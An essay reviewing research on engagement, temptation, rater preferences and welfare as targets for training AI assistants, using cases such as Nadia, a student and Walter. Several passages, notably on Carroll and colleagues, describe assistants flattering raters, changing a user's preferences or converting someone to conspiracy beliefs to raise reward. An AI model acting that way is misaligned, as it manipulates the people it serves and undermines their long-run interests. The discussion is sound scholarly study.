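Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the session from 6 items to 14 and changes her net utility from +4 to −4. But if she has foresight, she quits once p passes 5/6, so the company never sees the session of 14. Until then, it sees engagement rise with each increase in p. Engagement peaks at 10 items, where she would do just as well without the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

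The company could also have reached 10 items by making content that stayed useful for longer. With p at 0.5 and q at 8/9, the first part of the visit lasts 9 items on average and the second lasts 1, so the average session is again 10 items long. But the user now gains 8 from her visit, whereas in the first case she gained nothing.

The company in the model wants to maximise utility, and nothing in the model depends on advertising revenue or any other motive for keeping people online. But the company can observe only behaviour, so it treats a longer session as a sign of a happier user. That would be correct if p were zero and the value of each item stayed the same.

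The prediction that users quit depends on whether they foresee their own lapses. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who do *sophisticated* and people who don't *naive*. A fully naive user would keep coming back when p is 0.9, losing 4 on an average visit, and the company would see long sessions and no sign that she was worse off. The participants in the screen-time experiment predicted their use almost as well as sophisticated people would, but an error of even a few per cent could keep someone on a platform that she would be slightly better off without.

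The model is about engagement, so for AI assistants it applies most directly to the usage figures a company consults before a release. A preference comparison has no session to prolong, but it shares the underlying problem because a record of which response won doesn't show whether that response appealed to system 1 or system 2.

### Chips and salad

A real company can't adjust p by itself. It chooses features such as a video's topic or length, which together determine p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that the available content can produce the *content manifold*. The changes that increase engagement mostly make content more moreish if the available content is like junk food, but mostly make it more useful if it is like salad.

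Many manifolds have some of each. In one of the paper's examples, content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a livelier lecture might. If v is 2 + 0.8p, with q and W as before, net utility rises from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average between 13 and 14 items. A company that banned everything moreish would therefore leave its users worse off than one that stopped at 0.5. But session length keeps rising with p, so a company guided by it would have no reason to stop there.

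Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Temptation plays no part in that case, so a gap between engagement and welfare does not necessarily mean that users were tempted. They also show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

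A company needs more than session lengths to find out which kind of manifold it is on. It could ask people after each visit how satisfied they were and how long they had meant to stay. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. If people wanted 5 items and watched 10, the 5 extra items imply that p is 5/6. Minimising this kind of regret would be a poor goal in itself, since someone who never visits has no such regret.

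A company can also learn from behaviour if it looks beyond the length of a visit. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that the content is junk food. Many people leaving right after a suggested break is another sign, because the break gives them a chance to think. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on a designer's judgment about how a break or autoplay affects people, which can't come from the data alone.

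Allcott and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler way to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it when it is there but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would also want it in advance. By this test, flattery is addictive for Nadia but only engaging for Joan.

### Whether there is a rational agent to recover

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, with little argument, that system 2's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize a common way of defending such an assumption, which they call preference purification. An economist who purifies preferences treats departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly.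 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this implicitly pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent is supposed to have consistent preferences, which the economist can recover by subtracting the distortions. They think psychology gives us no reason to believe in any such agent.

Suppose we gave Nadia a perfect memory, full information and flawless logic. She would know exactly how much candid criticism would improve her novel, and how much more pleasant her evening would be with praise. But she would still have to decide how to weigh a better novel against a pleasant evening. She could give the evening little weight on Sunday and a lot on Monday without making an error of reasoning on either day. If so, removing her errors wouldn't leave her with one consistent preference between the two.

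This objection is much weaker against correcting mistaken beliefs, because we can say what a misinformed student would choose if she had her facts right. The student with present bias has no facts wrong, so anyone who calls her β a mistake needs to explain what she is mistaken about.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how well a person reasons, which raises the question of who inside her reasons correctly. Structural rationality is about whether her attitudes fit together, which we can assess without assuming that some part of her is already consistent. Nadia intends to finish a good novel, believes she needs criticism to do it, and chooses an assistant that gives her none. These conflict, however her mind works. I think this answers the charge about inner agents, but it doesn't establish the long-run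 criterion, because Nadia could resolve the conflict either by using the candid assistant or by giving up on writing a good novel.

A defender of this view can also rely on observed choices instead of inferring the long-run preference from a hypothetical agent. When people set time limits on their phones, their long-run preference is as observable as the preference they act on when tempted. But the two choices still conflict, and observing both doesn't settle which one reflects welfare.

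### Why Sunday should outrank Monday

One argument for Sunday's preference is that Nadia shares it on almost every other day. On Saturday she would choose the candid assistant for Monday evening, and on Tuesday she may well wish she had used it. She disagrees only on Monday evening. By Tuesday she no longer gives that evening extra weight, because her present bias now favors Tuesday. The extra weight seems to come from her position in time, much as a nearby tree looks taller than a distant one.

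An example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about self-control in the 1980s, undermines this argument. Ostapiuk (2022) retells it in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*. In a film of *Moby Dick*, the crew hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them not to, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling observes that a man in that position gives thanks when he feels no pain and expects none. Schelling says he does not know, for himself or for anyone else, whether an hour of agony is worth a life saved. The same doubt applies to counting the days when Nadia favours the candid assistant, because on those days she is not sitting alone with a harsh critique.

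Ostapiuk thinks Schelling can't find an answer because he is comparing amounts of utility. Ostapiuk instead distinguishes intentions from desires. An intention is a commitment a person makes by reasoning about what to do, while a desire arises without such reasoning. Ostapiuk argues that a person's intentions show what she really wants, and that acting on them makes her autonomous. This account works well if Nadia has decided on Sunday to turn flattery off, but it is less helpful for the student, who may have formed no intention and would merely have answered "teach me" if asked a week earlier. People also form intentions that are bad for them, such as a plan to work through every evening of the year, and then the desire to stop may be the better guide.

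The screen-time experiment offers some evidence on whether people still accept their earlier commitments when these begin to restrict them. Anyone with access to the limits could opt out of them for good, and only about 4% did. If people had come to see the limits as rules imposed by someone else, more of them would probably have left. Inertia could explain part of this, and some participants could override a limit temporarily without opting out. Still, the low opt-out rate supports the long-run criterion better than a survey answer would, because these people had experienced the drawbacks of the limits.

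Another difficulty is that this view gives little weight to the tempted person's enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for net utility leaves out system 1's values, so everything in the second part of a visit counts as worth nothing to the user. Suppose instead that we count enjoyment worth e from each of those items. When p is 0.9, her net utility becomes 5 − 9 × (1 − e), which is positive when e is greater than 4/9. Enjoyment worth slightly less than half as much as her time can therefore reverse the conclusion that the visit harms her.

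The natural reply is that system 2 already counts pleasure at whatever weight she thinks it deserves on reflection. Setting e to zero then assumes that, on reflection, she sees no value in the second part of the visit. This is easy to believe of an hour of scrolling she can barely remember, but much harder to believe of praise on an evening when she was lonely.

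## The view that raters comparing answers are not tempted

Nadia and the student choose for themselves, at the moment when the tempting option would bring them comfort or relief. A paid rater usually compares responses to somebody else's request. She has no homework due and no novel to finish, she sees both responses side by side with written criteria, and she is paid the same whichever she picks. On this view, temptation affects what people consume but has little effect on comparisons. Raters still make mistakes, but from ignorance, haste or a weakness for long and polished answers.

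Developers seem to rely on the view that raters are not tempted more often than anyone argues for it. Lambert and colleagues distinguish the assumptions an academic field states from the presumptions practitioners work by, and this view is best seen as a presumption. A developer who responds to bad choices with clearer guidelines and attention checks is treating them as a quality control problem. Those measures would do little about a rater who understood the guidelines and was tempted anyway.

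If the view is right, a developer who wants to train on the student's long-run preference could get it from a stranger, without having to ask her a week ahead. A rater who weights the evening and the following week equally would count the lesson's full lead of 3 and pick the lesson about 95% of the time, while the student picks it only 35% of the time on the night.

### Instructions to raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label training data and evaluate responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. Its written instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final evaluations. OpenAI defined a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, and it warned raters about long, rambling answers. For borderline cases, it suggested asking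 which response they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. These instructions guard against errors of fact and style, but a rater could follow them faithfully and still favour a response that the user would regret.

Companies publish few of their current instructions, so the more recent examples come from research teams. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of answers on discussion platforms, annotators picked the one they would prefer to "like or endorse". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) instead gave six annotators a description of a person, asked which of two coding responses served that person better, and told them not to judge correctness.

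The view that raters are not tempted fits well only when they are asked which answer would serve a described person, because they are then acting as advisers. A rater asked which answer she would like to receive has to imagine needing it herself.

### Films for tonight and films for later

The best support for the view comes from studies showing that people choose films differently when they aren't about to watch them. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose films either one at a time or several together, with most of the latter to be watched later. People who chose several together picked more highbrow films. Likewise, people who chose several lottery tickets together picked fewer of the tempting kind, which showed at once whether they had won, and more of the kind entered in a later draw.

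Some of this difference has nothing to do with temptation. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, had already found that people choose more variety when they pick several things together than when they pick each one just before consuming it. Someone who loves comedies may add a serious film only because three comedies look like too many. Farrell (2004), in *More on Netflix*, prints an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who raises another doubt. Vices are supposed to do harm later, and Stilwell can't see much difference in harm between watching *The Mask* and watching *Schindler's List*.

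Film rentals avoid the problem of variety, because they also show what people do with films they have already chosen. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Customers ranked the films they wanted in a queue, kept up to three at a time and paid no late fees. They therefore chose films in advance, but decided in the moment whether to watch them. Over four months and 101,545 rentals, customers held films longer if they offered more long-term value and less immediate pleasure. A customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

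Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers rented consecutively. Customers returned the films in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier one, and 11.3% of the time when the second was. Adjusting for film length and differences between customers reduced the gap to 1.3 percentage points. Milkman and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, since some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived. Distance from the moment of watching seems to have a small effect here. The pressure of homework due tonight may be stronger than the appeal of an action film, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

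The 145 volunteers who scored the films for Milkman and colleagues resemble paid raters more closely than the customers do. They were not about to watch anything, and they rated each film once for how much it was a "want" and once for how much it was a "should". Individual raters disagreed a great deal, and only about a fifth of the variation in their scores came from differences between films. But averages over eight or nine raters were fairly reliable, and scores derived from them predicted which films customers would leave unwatched. So people who aren't tempted can recognise what will tempt others, at least when asked about it separately. Raters who are asked only which response is better must each decide whether immediate appeal counts in a response's favour.

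### What distance costs

Choosing from a distance also means choosing with less information. Dean explains this with an example based on work by Strack and Taubinsky. Someone chooses today between an apple and a chocolate for tomorrow, when she is equally likely to crave sugar or not. The apple is worth 1 to her without the craving and 0 with it, and the chocolate is worth −1 without it and 1 with it. She chooses the apple, which is worth 1/2 on average, while the chocolate is worth 0. If she can revise her choice tomorrow, she will switch to the chocolate half the time, when she craves sugar, so she will always get 1.

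All her switches are towards chocolate, although she has no present bias. One-way switching is therefore weaker evidence of temptation than it seems, both in the film study and in the Amsterdam snack experiment. A customer may queue a documentary fully intending to watch it, then come home exhausted. Milkman and colleagues reply that the extra time customers held worthy films shrank as they gained experience, which would be odd if holding them had been the best policy all along. That is reasonable evidence that temptation played a part, though customers might also have become better at predicting how they would feel in the evening.

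A rater is always in the position of the person choosing today. She doesn't feel the craving, but she also doesn't know whether the user does, so in this example her choice brings only half the benefit of a better-informed one. Read and colleagues end their paper by asking whether choosing items together or one at a time comes closer to what people "really" want. Someone who thinks the chooser knows best would see the rater's detachment as a defect, while someone who goes by long-run preferences would see it as the reason to rely on her.

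### Choosing for someone else

The film studies vary when a person chooses, but hiring a rater also changes who chooses. The evidence on the effect of that change is mixed. In *What Is for Me Is Not for You* (2011), Albrecht and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between earlier and later rewards. Brain areas associated with reward became more active when an immediate reward was for the chooser, but not when it was for someone else. People also chose more patiently for others than for themselves. These results are close to what the view predicts.

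Juliano Laran found in *Goal Management in Sequential Choices* (2010) that people making a series of choices for themselves balanced indulgence with restraint, but chose more indulgently for others. A host wants to please his guests and may feel that it isn't his place to put them on a diet. A rater who wants the user to be happy could favour flattery for the same reason, without being tempted by it herself.

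The two findings are compatible, since one concerns waiting for a larger reward and the other concerns pleasure. A rater's task can involve both. Neither experiment asked people to compare pieces of text under written guidelines, so we can't infer from them which tendency would be stronger in raters. That might depend on the guidelines, since telling raters to "serve this person's goals" encourages patience, while telling them to "pick the one the user would like" encourages indulgence.

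### Haste, length and the rater's own temptation

Raters do respond to quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares direct comparison with scoring against an expert-written checklist, using responses of deliberately varied quality. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the higher-quality response 66.9% of the time, and their choices recovered the quality differences better than checklist scores did. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for the checklist. But under one assumption about the effect of length, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that share may reflect real quality, since longer answers can be better, but the result is consistent with the claim that surface features account for many of raters' errors.

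Raters are also inconsistent in ways that look like noise. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and agreement rates can't distinguish temptation from noise. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the changes mostly went in one direction.

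Raters may hurry because of a temptation of their own, unrelated to the user. A rater paid by the task can earn more per hour by reading less, and even one on an hourly wage may want to finish a tedious pair quickly. Dean reports an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which people divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date. Their choices implied a β of about 0.89 for effort, compared with 0.97 for money. Paid workers also recognise the problem. In the Mysore study, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay if they missed a target and gave them nothing extra if they met it. They chose this contract 36% of the time when they came to work, and having the option raised output.

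Suppose the rater's wish to finish adds a pull of c towards whichever response is easier to judge. A finished solution is often easier to check than a lesson, which has to suit a particular student. In that case, the lesson's lead falls from 3 to 3 − c. If c is 1, the rater picks the lesson in 88% of comparisons instead of 95%, and if c is more than 3, she usually picks the solution. The data would look as if she shared the student's temptation, even though she only wanted to finish. If the lesson were easier to judge, the same pull would favour the lesson.

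A rater who imagines being the user can feel the same temptation. Suppose some raters picture the student's evening so vividly that they choose as she would, while the rest give both weeks equal weight. The pooled comparisons would favour the solution only if more than about three-quarters of raters chose as she would. If half did, the lesson would win about 65% of comparisons, and its lead in learned reward would shrink from 3 to about 0.6. The reward model would still rank the two responses correctly by her long-run preference, but it would give the assistant a much weaker incentive to teach.

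### When the person served casts the vote

On public voting sites, the rater and the user are the same person again. LMArena, the best known, shows visitors two responses to their own prompt and hides the models' names until they vote. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Visitors follow no guidelines. Developers care about the ranking because it brings publicity.

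In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that it had tuned for conversation, with long, chatty answers and many emojis. That version reached second place, and the one Meta later released ranked far lower. The episode shows that voters reward a style of writing, but not that they were tempted. Some may have mistaken enthusiasm for quality, and others may have liked the style and still preferred it the next day. LMArena had already introduced a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, treating the problem as one of surface style.

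Side-by-side voting also differs from ordinary consumption because the voter gets both answers. The student can copy the solution and then vote for the lesson. Voting for the solution would give her nothing she doesn't already have, so her vote is closer to an opinion than a choice. She is therefore less tempted, though she may still vote for whichever response she enjoyed more. Many visitors come to test the models with puzzles and have no use for either answer.

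A thumbs-up button removes most of this protection against temptation, because the user needed the response, has just read it and sees no alternative. If Nadia gives a thumbs-up to praise for her chapter, the click may record how she feels about the praise, and she sees nothing on the screen to remind her what candid criticism would have offered.

The table grades each source by how exposed it is to the user's temptation. The grades are based on the reasons given, because nobody has measured all these sources on the same requests.

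| Source of feedback | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater advising on someone else's request | Low | Has no use for the answer; her main temptation is to finish quickly |
| Paid rater picking the answer she would like to receive | Low to moderate | Has to imagine the need, and may import the pull with it |
| Paid rater who also wrote the prompt | Moderate | Can enjoy agreement with her own words, but may have invented the request |
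| Visitor to a public voting site | Moderate | Judges replies to her own prompt without guidelines, but sees both and may only be testing |
| User picking between two responses in a product | Moderate to high | Has a real need, but sees the alternative |
| User giving a thumbs-up | High | Has a real need and reacts to one response she has just read |
| Engagement | Highest | Giving in to temptation is itself counted as a sign of value |

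A low grade for temptation doesn't make a source better overall. The people at the bottom of the table know most about their own needs, which the rater at the top may know almost nothing about.

### A direct test

Existing studies contain parts of the experiment that would test this view. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated their own conversations with an assistant, and then outside annotators rated the same conversations as if they were those people. The two sets of ratings can be compared, but the study didn't vary how tempted the original raters were.

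A fuller test could ask students with real homework to choose between a solution and a lesson, randomly assigning each to choose either a week before the homework is due or on the evening it is due. Each student would receive only the response she picked. Paid raters, told when the homework was due, would judge the same pairs, some as advisers and some imagining themselves as the student. Half of all participants would also learn how much each kind of help usually improves exam results, to separate temptation from mistaken belief. Paying some raters by the hour and others by the task would show how much their own haste affects their judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses eye tracking to study how annotators read pairs of responses, and the same method could show who had skimmed the lesson.

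If the view is right, an approaching deadline will make students more likely to choose the solution, even when they know what they lose by it, but will not change the advisers' picks. If the advisers' picks shift as much as the students' do, the view is wrong. If the only raters whose picks shift are those who imagine being the student, developers could fix much of the problem by changing the question. The sample size needed depends on how strong the temptation is. A few dozen students would be enough if the deadline raised the solution's share from 14% to 65%, as in the invented numbers. An 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the film study's (11.3% versus 13.3%) would require about 4,200 independent comparisons in each group.

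## The view that welfare is more than any preference

This view holds that even a calm, settled preference can be a poor measure of welfare. The first three views, by contrast, disagree about whose preference to trust and when to ask for it.

Suppose Walter, a retired man who lives alone, spends an hour every night talking to a chatbot designed to act as a friend. He would make the same choice a week or a year ahead, so he isn't giving in to temptation. He also has no false beliefs about the app, and he knows that it is software and that it agrees with him more than a friend would. He has thought about all this and is content. Bernheim and Rangel's rule and the long-run criterion both count the talks as better for him than going without them. Many people would still be uneasy about his evenings, and the question is whether they have a good reason.

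### What a better-informed Walter would want

The account of welfare closest to actual preferences is based on what a person would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test for such desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and a desire counts as rational if he still has it afterward.

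In 1986, Peter Railton recast the better-informed person as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Walter is what a fully informed and clear-headed Walter would want the actual Walter to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would be hard to digest. A better-informed Lonnie would therefore want him to drink clear fluids. What the informed Lonnie wants for himself can differ from what he would advise. He doesn't need a doctor's opinion, since he already knows everything, but he may well want the actual Lonnie to get one.

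Idealisation deals with mistaken belief more thoroughly than asking on a Sunday does, because people can be calm and wrong. It might also reduce temptation, since a student who pictured next week's exam as vividly as tonight's relief might no longer discount the exam. But this depends on how she pictures it, and J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways. Walter could learn about his evenings from a statistic on social contact, a film of himself talking to a phone, or a memory of how quiet the house was before. All three could be accurate and still leave him with different desires.

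David Sobel raised a further difficulty in 1994. To compare a life of nightly talks with a life among close friends, Walter has to know what each is like, and a description may not tell him. If he lives one after the other, the first will affect how he experiences the second. Wiping his memory in between prevents that, but he must eventually remember both lives at once, and he may not weigh them fairly when he does. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who could take in every such perspective would have a very different character from the original person. Walter could reasonably ask why such a person's wishes should have authority over him.

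Railton's version partly answers Rosati, because the adviser has to say what he wants for Walter as Walter is. But the adviser may still be unsympathetic. Sobel worried that the adviser might see an ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and find little in it worth having.

A more modest reply drops the requirement of full information. We could ask what Walter would prefer if he had spent one year in a choir and made friends there, but otherwise knew only what he knows now. If the order of his experiences changes his answer, we can treat the two lives as unranked. These changes make idealisation more plausible, and Sobel himself later defended a preference-based account of welfare. But a developer still can't ask the better-informed Walter what he prefers, so it has to guess, and it may have a commercial interest in the answer.

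### Felt experience and friendship

A hedonist, who thinks welfare consists in felt experience, would treat Walter's endorsement only as evidence of how his evenings feel. Suppose an evening alone is worth 2 to him, an evening with the chatbot 5, and an evening with friends 8, and that without the chatbot, loneliness would drive him to join the choir. If he then saw friends two evenings a week and spent the other five alone, his average would be about 3.7, which is below the 5 he gets with the chatbot, so the hedonist would want him to keep the chatbot. If he saw friends four evenings a week, his average would be about 5.4, and the hedonist would want him to give the chatbot up.

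On an objective-list account, friendship makes Walter's life better whether or not he wants it. The chatbot can't be glad to see him or need his help, so the talks contain little friendship, however warm they feel. Two evenings a week with the choir might therefore be better for him even though his average mood would drop. But most lists also include autonomy, and Walter chose his evenings freely, so we have to weigh autonomy against friendship. The objection to the chatbot also depends on whether he would otherwise go to the choir. If he would sit alone without the app, the talks take no friendship away from him and give him some comfort.

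Walter's contentment may itself result from isolation. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities often reconcile themselves to deprivation. Philosophers call the resulting preferences *adaptive*. If Walter stopped hoping for friends years ago, he may want the chatbot because he has settled for it. Gabriel describes such people as mistakenly believing that they are entitled to no more, so Walter's preference would rest partly on a mistaken belief. But Walter could judge his prospects correctly and still have lowered his hopes to fit them, and then no new fact would change his mind.

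A defender of preferences can reply that outsiders could say the same of anyone who is happy with less than the outsiders would want for themselves. This is a fair warning, so calling a preference "adaptive" requires some evidence about how it arose. For example, it would help to know whether Walter turned down company before he had the app or only stopped looking for company afterwards.

### Six possible targets

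In his paper, Gabriel, who works for Google DeepMind, distinguishes six answers to the question of what an AI system should be aligned with. They are easy to confuse because researchers use words like "values" and "intentions" loosely. The right-hand column below shows how each answer applies to the student with homework.

| The assistant does | For the student |
|---|---|
| What she instructs | Solves question 3 because she typed "3", although she plainly meant 4 |
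| What she intends | Solves question 4 |
| What her behaviour reveals she prefers | Offers a solution unasked, because she has taken one all term |
| What she would want if rational and informed | Teaches her, if present bias counts as irrational |
| What is in her interest, objectively speaking | Teaches her, if learning is worth the lost evening |
| What it morally ought to do | Also considers whether a copied solution is unfair to her classmates |

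RLHF comes closest to the third target, revealed preferences, and Gabriel doubts that these deserve any authority. He points out that people want things that harm them, for reasons such as ignorance, addiction and steep discounting of the future, which include both mistaken belief and temptation. The fourth target, informed preferences, removes errors of fact and reasoning, but Gabriel agrees with David Hume that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can still want anything, including her own harm.

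Gabriel is more favourable to the fifth target. He thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, education, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He is probably right about what belongs on the list, but Walter's case depends on how to weigh the items, and agreement on the list doesn't help with that. Gabriel himself goes beyond the fifth target because it leaves out other people. Stealing, for example, may be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

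He therefore prefers the sixth, in the form of principles that combine a person's wishes with limits on them. He thinks developers should look for a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory and install it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. There is less agreement on what should replace them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding merely instrumental ones. A developer could collect these criteria by asking users about choices they have made. But Walter might answer that he values being listened to, in which case this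 definition would give no more reason to overrule him than his preferences did.

### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that aligning an assistant means satisfying somebody's preferences. They argue that preferences come from values and reasons. Nadia, for instance, prefers candid criticism on a Sunday because she wants to write a good novel, and an assistant that knew only her preference would not know that reason.

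Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also read a preference comparison as a judgment of how good each response is of its kind, like a judgment at a dog show. A rater who decides which response follows an instruction better isn't saying which one would make the user's life go better. A reward model trained on her picks can therefore be a reasonable guide to that kind of task, but they don't expect it to represent what a person wants across contexts or over a long period. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that the training signal is a snapshot, while users and the world keep changing. The reading fits a paid rater with written criteria well, but it fits Nadia less well when she gives a thumbs-up to praise because it cheered her up.

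Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks where people know how to trade off their values, and give maths homework as an example. The student is a counterexample because she favours learning over relief when asked a week ahead, but relief over learning on the night.

The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower role would be held to criteria that suit that role. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standard and agree to it. One attraction is that people can agree on what a role requires without agreeing about welfare. For example, most people would say that a tutor who hands over the answers is a bad tutor, even if the student would rather have the answers.

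Walter's app is a harder case because its role is unclear. A good friend would nag him to go out more, while a good entertainer would not. The stakeholders, including the company that sells the app, would have to agree on its role before they could agree on the standard.

### When the assistant changes what people want

Any standard based on preferences, even idealised ones, has a further problem if the assistant can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier. If it succeeds, she will no longer want to eat well, even when she chooses in advance. Her long-run preference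 will then agree with her choices in the moment, so no commitment choice will reveal a conflict.

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. At each step the assistant takes an action a in a state s, which leads to a new state s′, and the person scores the result as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, meaning whatever affects the scoring, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, so a developer who wants to maximise the total score has to specify which θ to use for the scoring.

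In one of their worked cases, the assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100 when he holds his original views and at +100 when he is a believer. The table follows him for ten steps from his original views, counting inaction as 0.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
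|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's, as he is at each step | Converts him, for −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Final reward | Bob's, as he is at the end | Converts him, for 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Bob's, as he was at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's, as he would have been without the assistant | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, with any influence on him forbidden | Nothing |
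| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's; none may do worse than under inaction | Nothing |

Although doing nothing seems right for Bob, Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the assistant urges Walter to go to choir practice. He hates being pushed and scores it at −100 today. Once he has friends there, he scores the same pushing at +100, though he would drift back to his old evenings if it stopped. Real-time and final reward now favour a change he would come to welcome, while the five objectives that protected Bob leave Walter at home. A designer who uses privileged reward can treat the two cases differently, but only by deciding in advance whether Walter's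 present or later score is right.

Initial reward has other faults. If Bob is already a believer at the start, an assistant that optimizes initial reward keeps him a believer, and would draw him back in if he recovered. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that acts on that ambition encourages him to pursue a life he turns out to dislike.

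Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to final reward because raters judge a response after reading it. This gives the assistant an incentive to win them over with flattery or by sounding authoritative. But the researchers also list RLHF under myopic reward, since it can be seen as scoring one response at a time, and they say that all such matches depend on simplifications.

ParetoUD effectively gives each possible version of the person a veto. The paper that proposes it concedes that it may often permit nothing except inaction. The paper finds none of the eight objectives it considers satisfactory, and says designers will probably have to make contested judgments about which influence is acceptable.

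### Proposals from 2026

Three papers from 2026 go further and argue for standards that developers should aim for. None of them reports results from an assistant trained to the standard it recommends.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, write from Google Research and Google DeepMind. They use "alignment myopia" for training that relies on immediate preferences and neglects what follows from repeated use. In place of the comparison's single verdict they would consider four facets of well-being:

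- cognitive capacity, where an assistant may save effort now and weaken skills later
- social health, where it may relieve loneliness but make people less tolerant of friction with others
- affective well-being, where it may comfort someone and also make them dependent
- identity and agency, where it may give people room to explore who they are but erode trust in their own judgment.

The paper cites other researchers' studies for each risk, and training on immediate preferences is not the only cause it identifies. The research it reviews on companion chatbots suggests that people with moderate social networks can benefit over the long term, while others may come to depend on the app or withdraw from other people. Walter has few friends, so the risks may apply to him more than the benefits. But the four facets are not weighted, so they don't settle whether his comfort, which falls under one,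 outweighs his lost friendships, which fall under another.

Denton and colleagues call on developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. They warn of paternalism and point out that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures. Stating these choices would make them easier to criticise, but developers would still make them.

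In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being, and to let users decide whether to turn it on. A user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with her, or a coach who challenges her. The provider would judge the mode by outcomes days or weeks later, such as less regret or more progress towards the user's goals.

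They suggest measuring these outcomes partly with existing questionnaires, so the provider's choice of questionnaire matters. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how much they agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal," so Walter might score well on it. He might score worse on the PERMA Profiler, which also asks about relationships and meaning.

They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the user chooses the role, hears a short reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and can always overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Nadia's picking the coach on a Sunday is close to a commitment choice, but she can still switch to the concierge on Monday evening, just when she is tempted. Delaying the switch, as with the screen-time limits, would make her choice more binding but the mode more paternalistic. Walter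 would probably never opt in, so the mode would not help him if his evenings are bad for him despite his considered approval.

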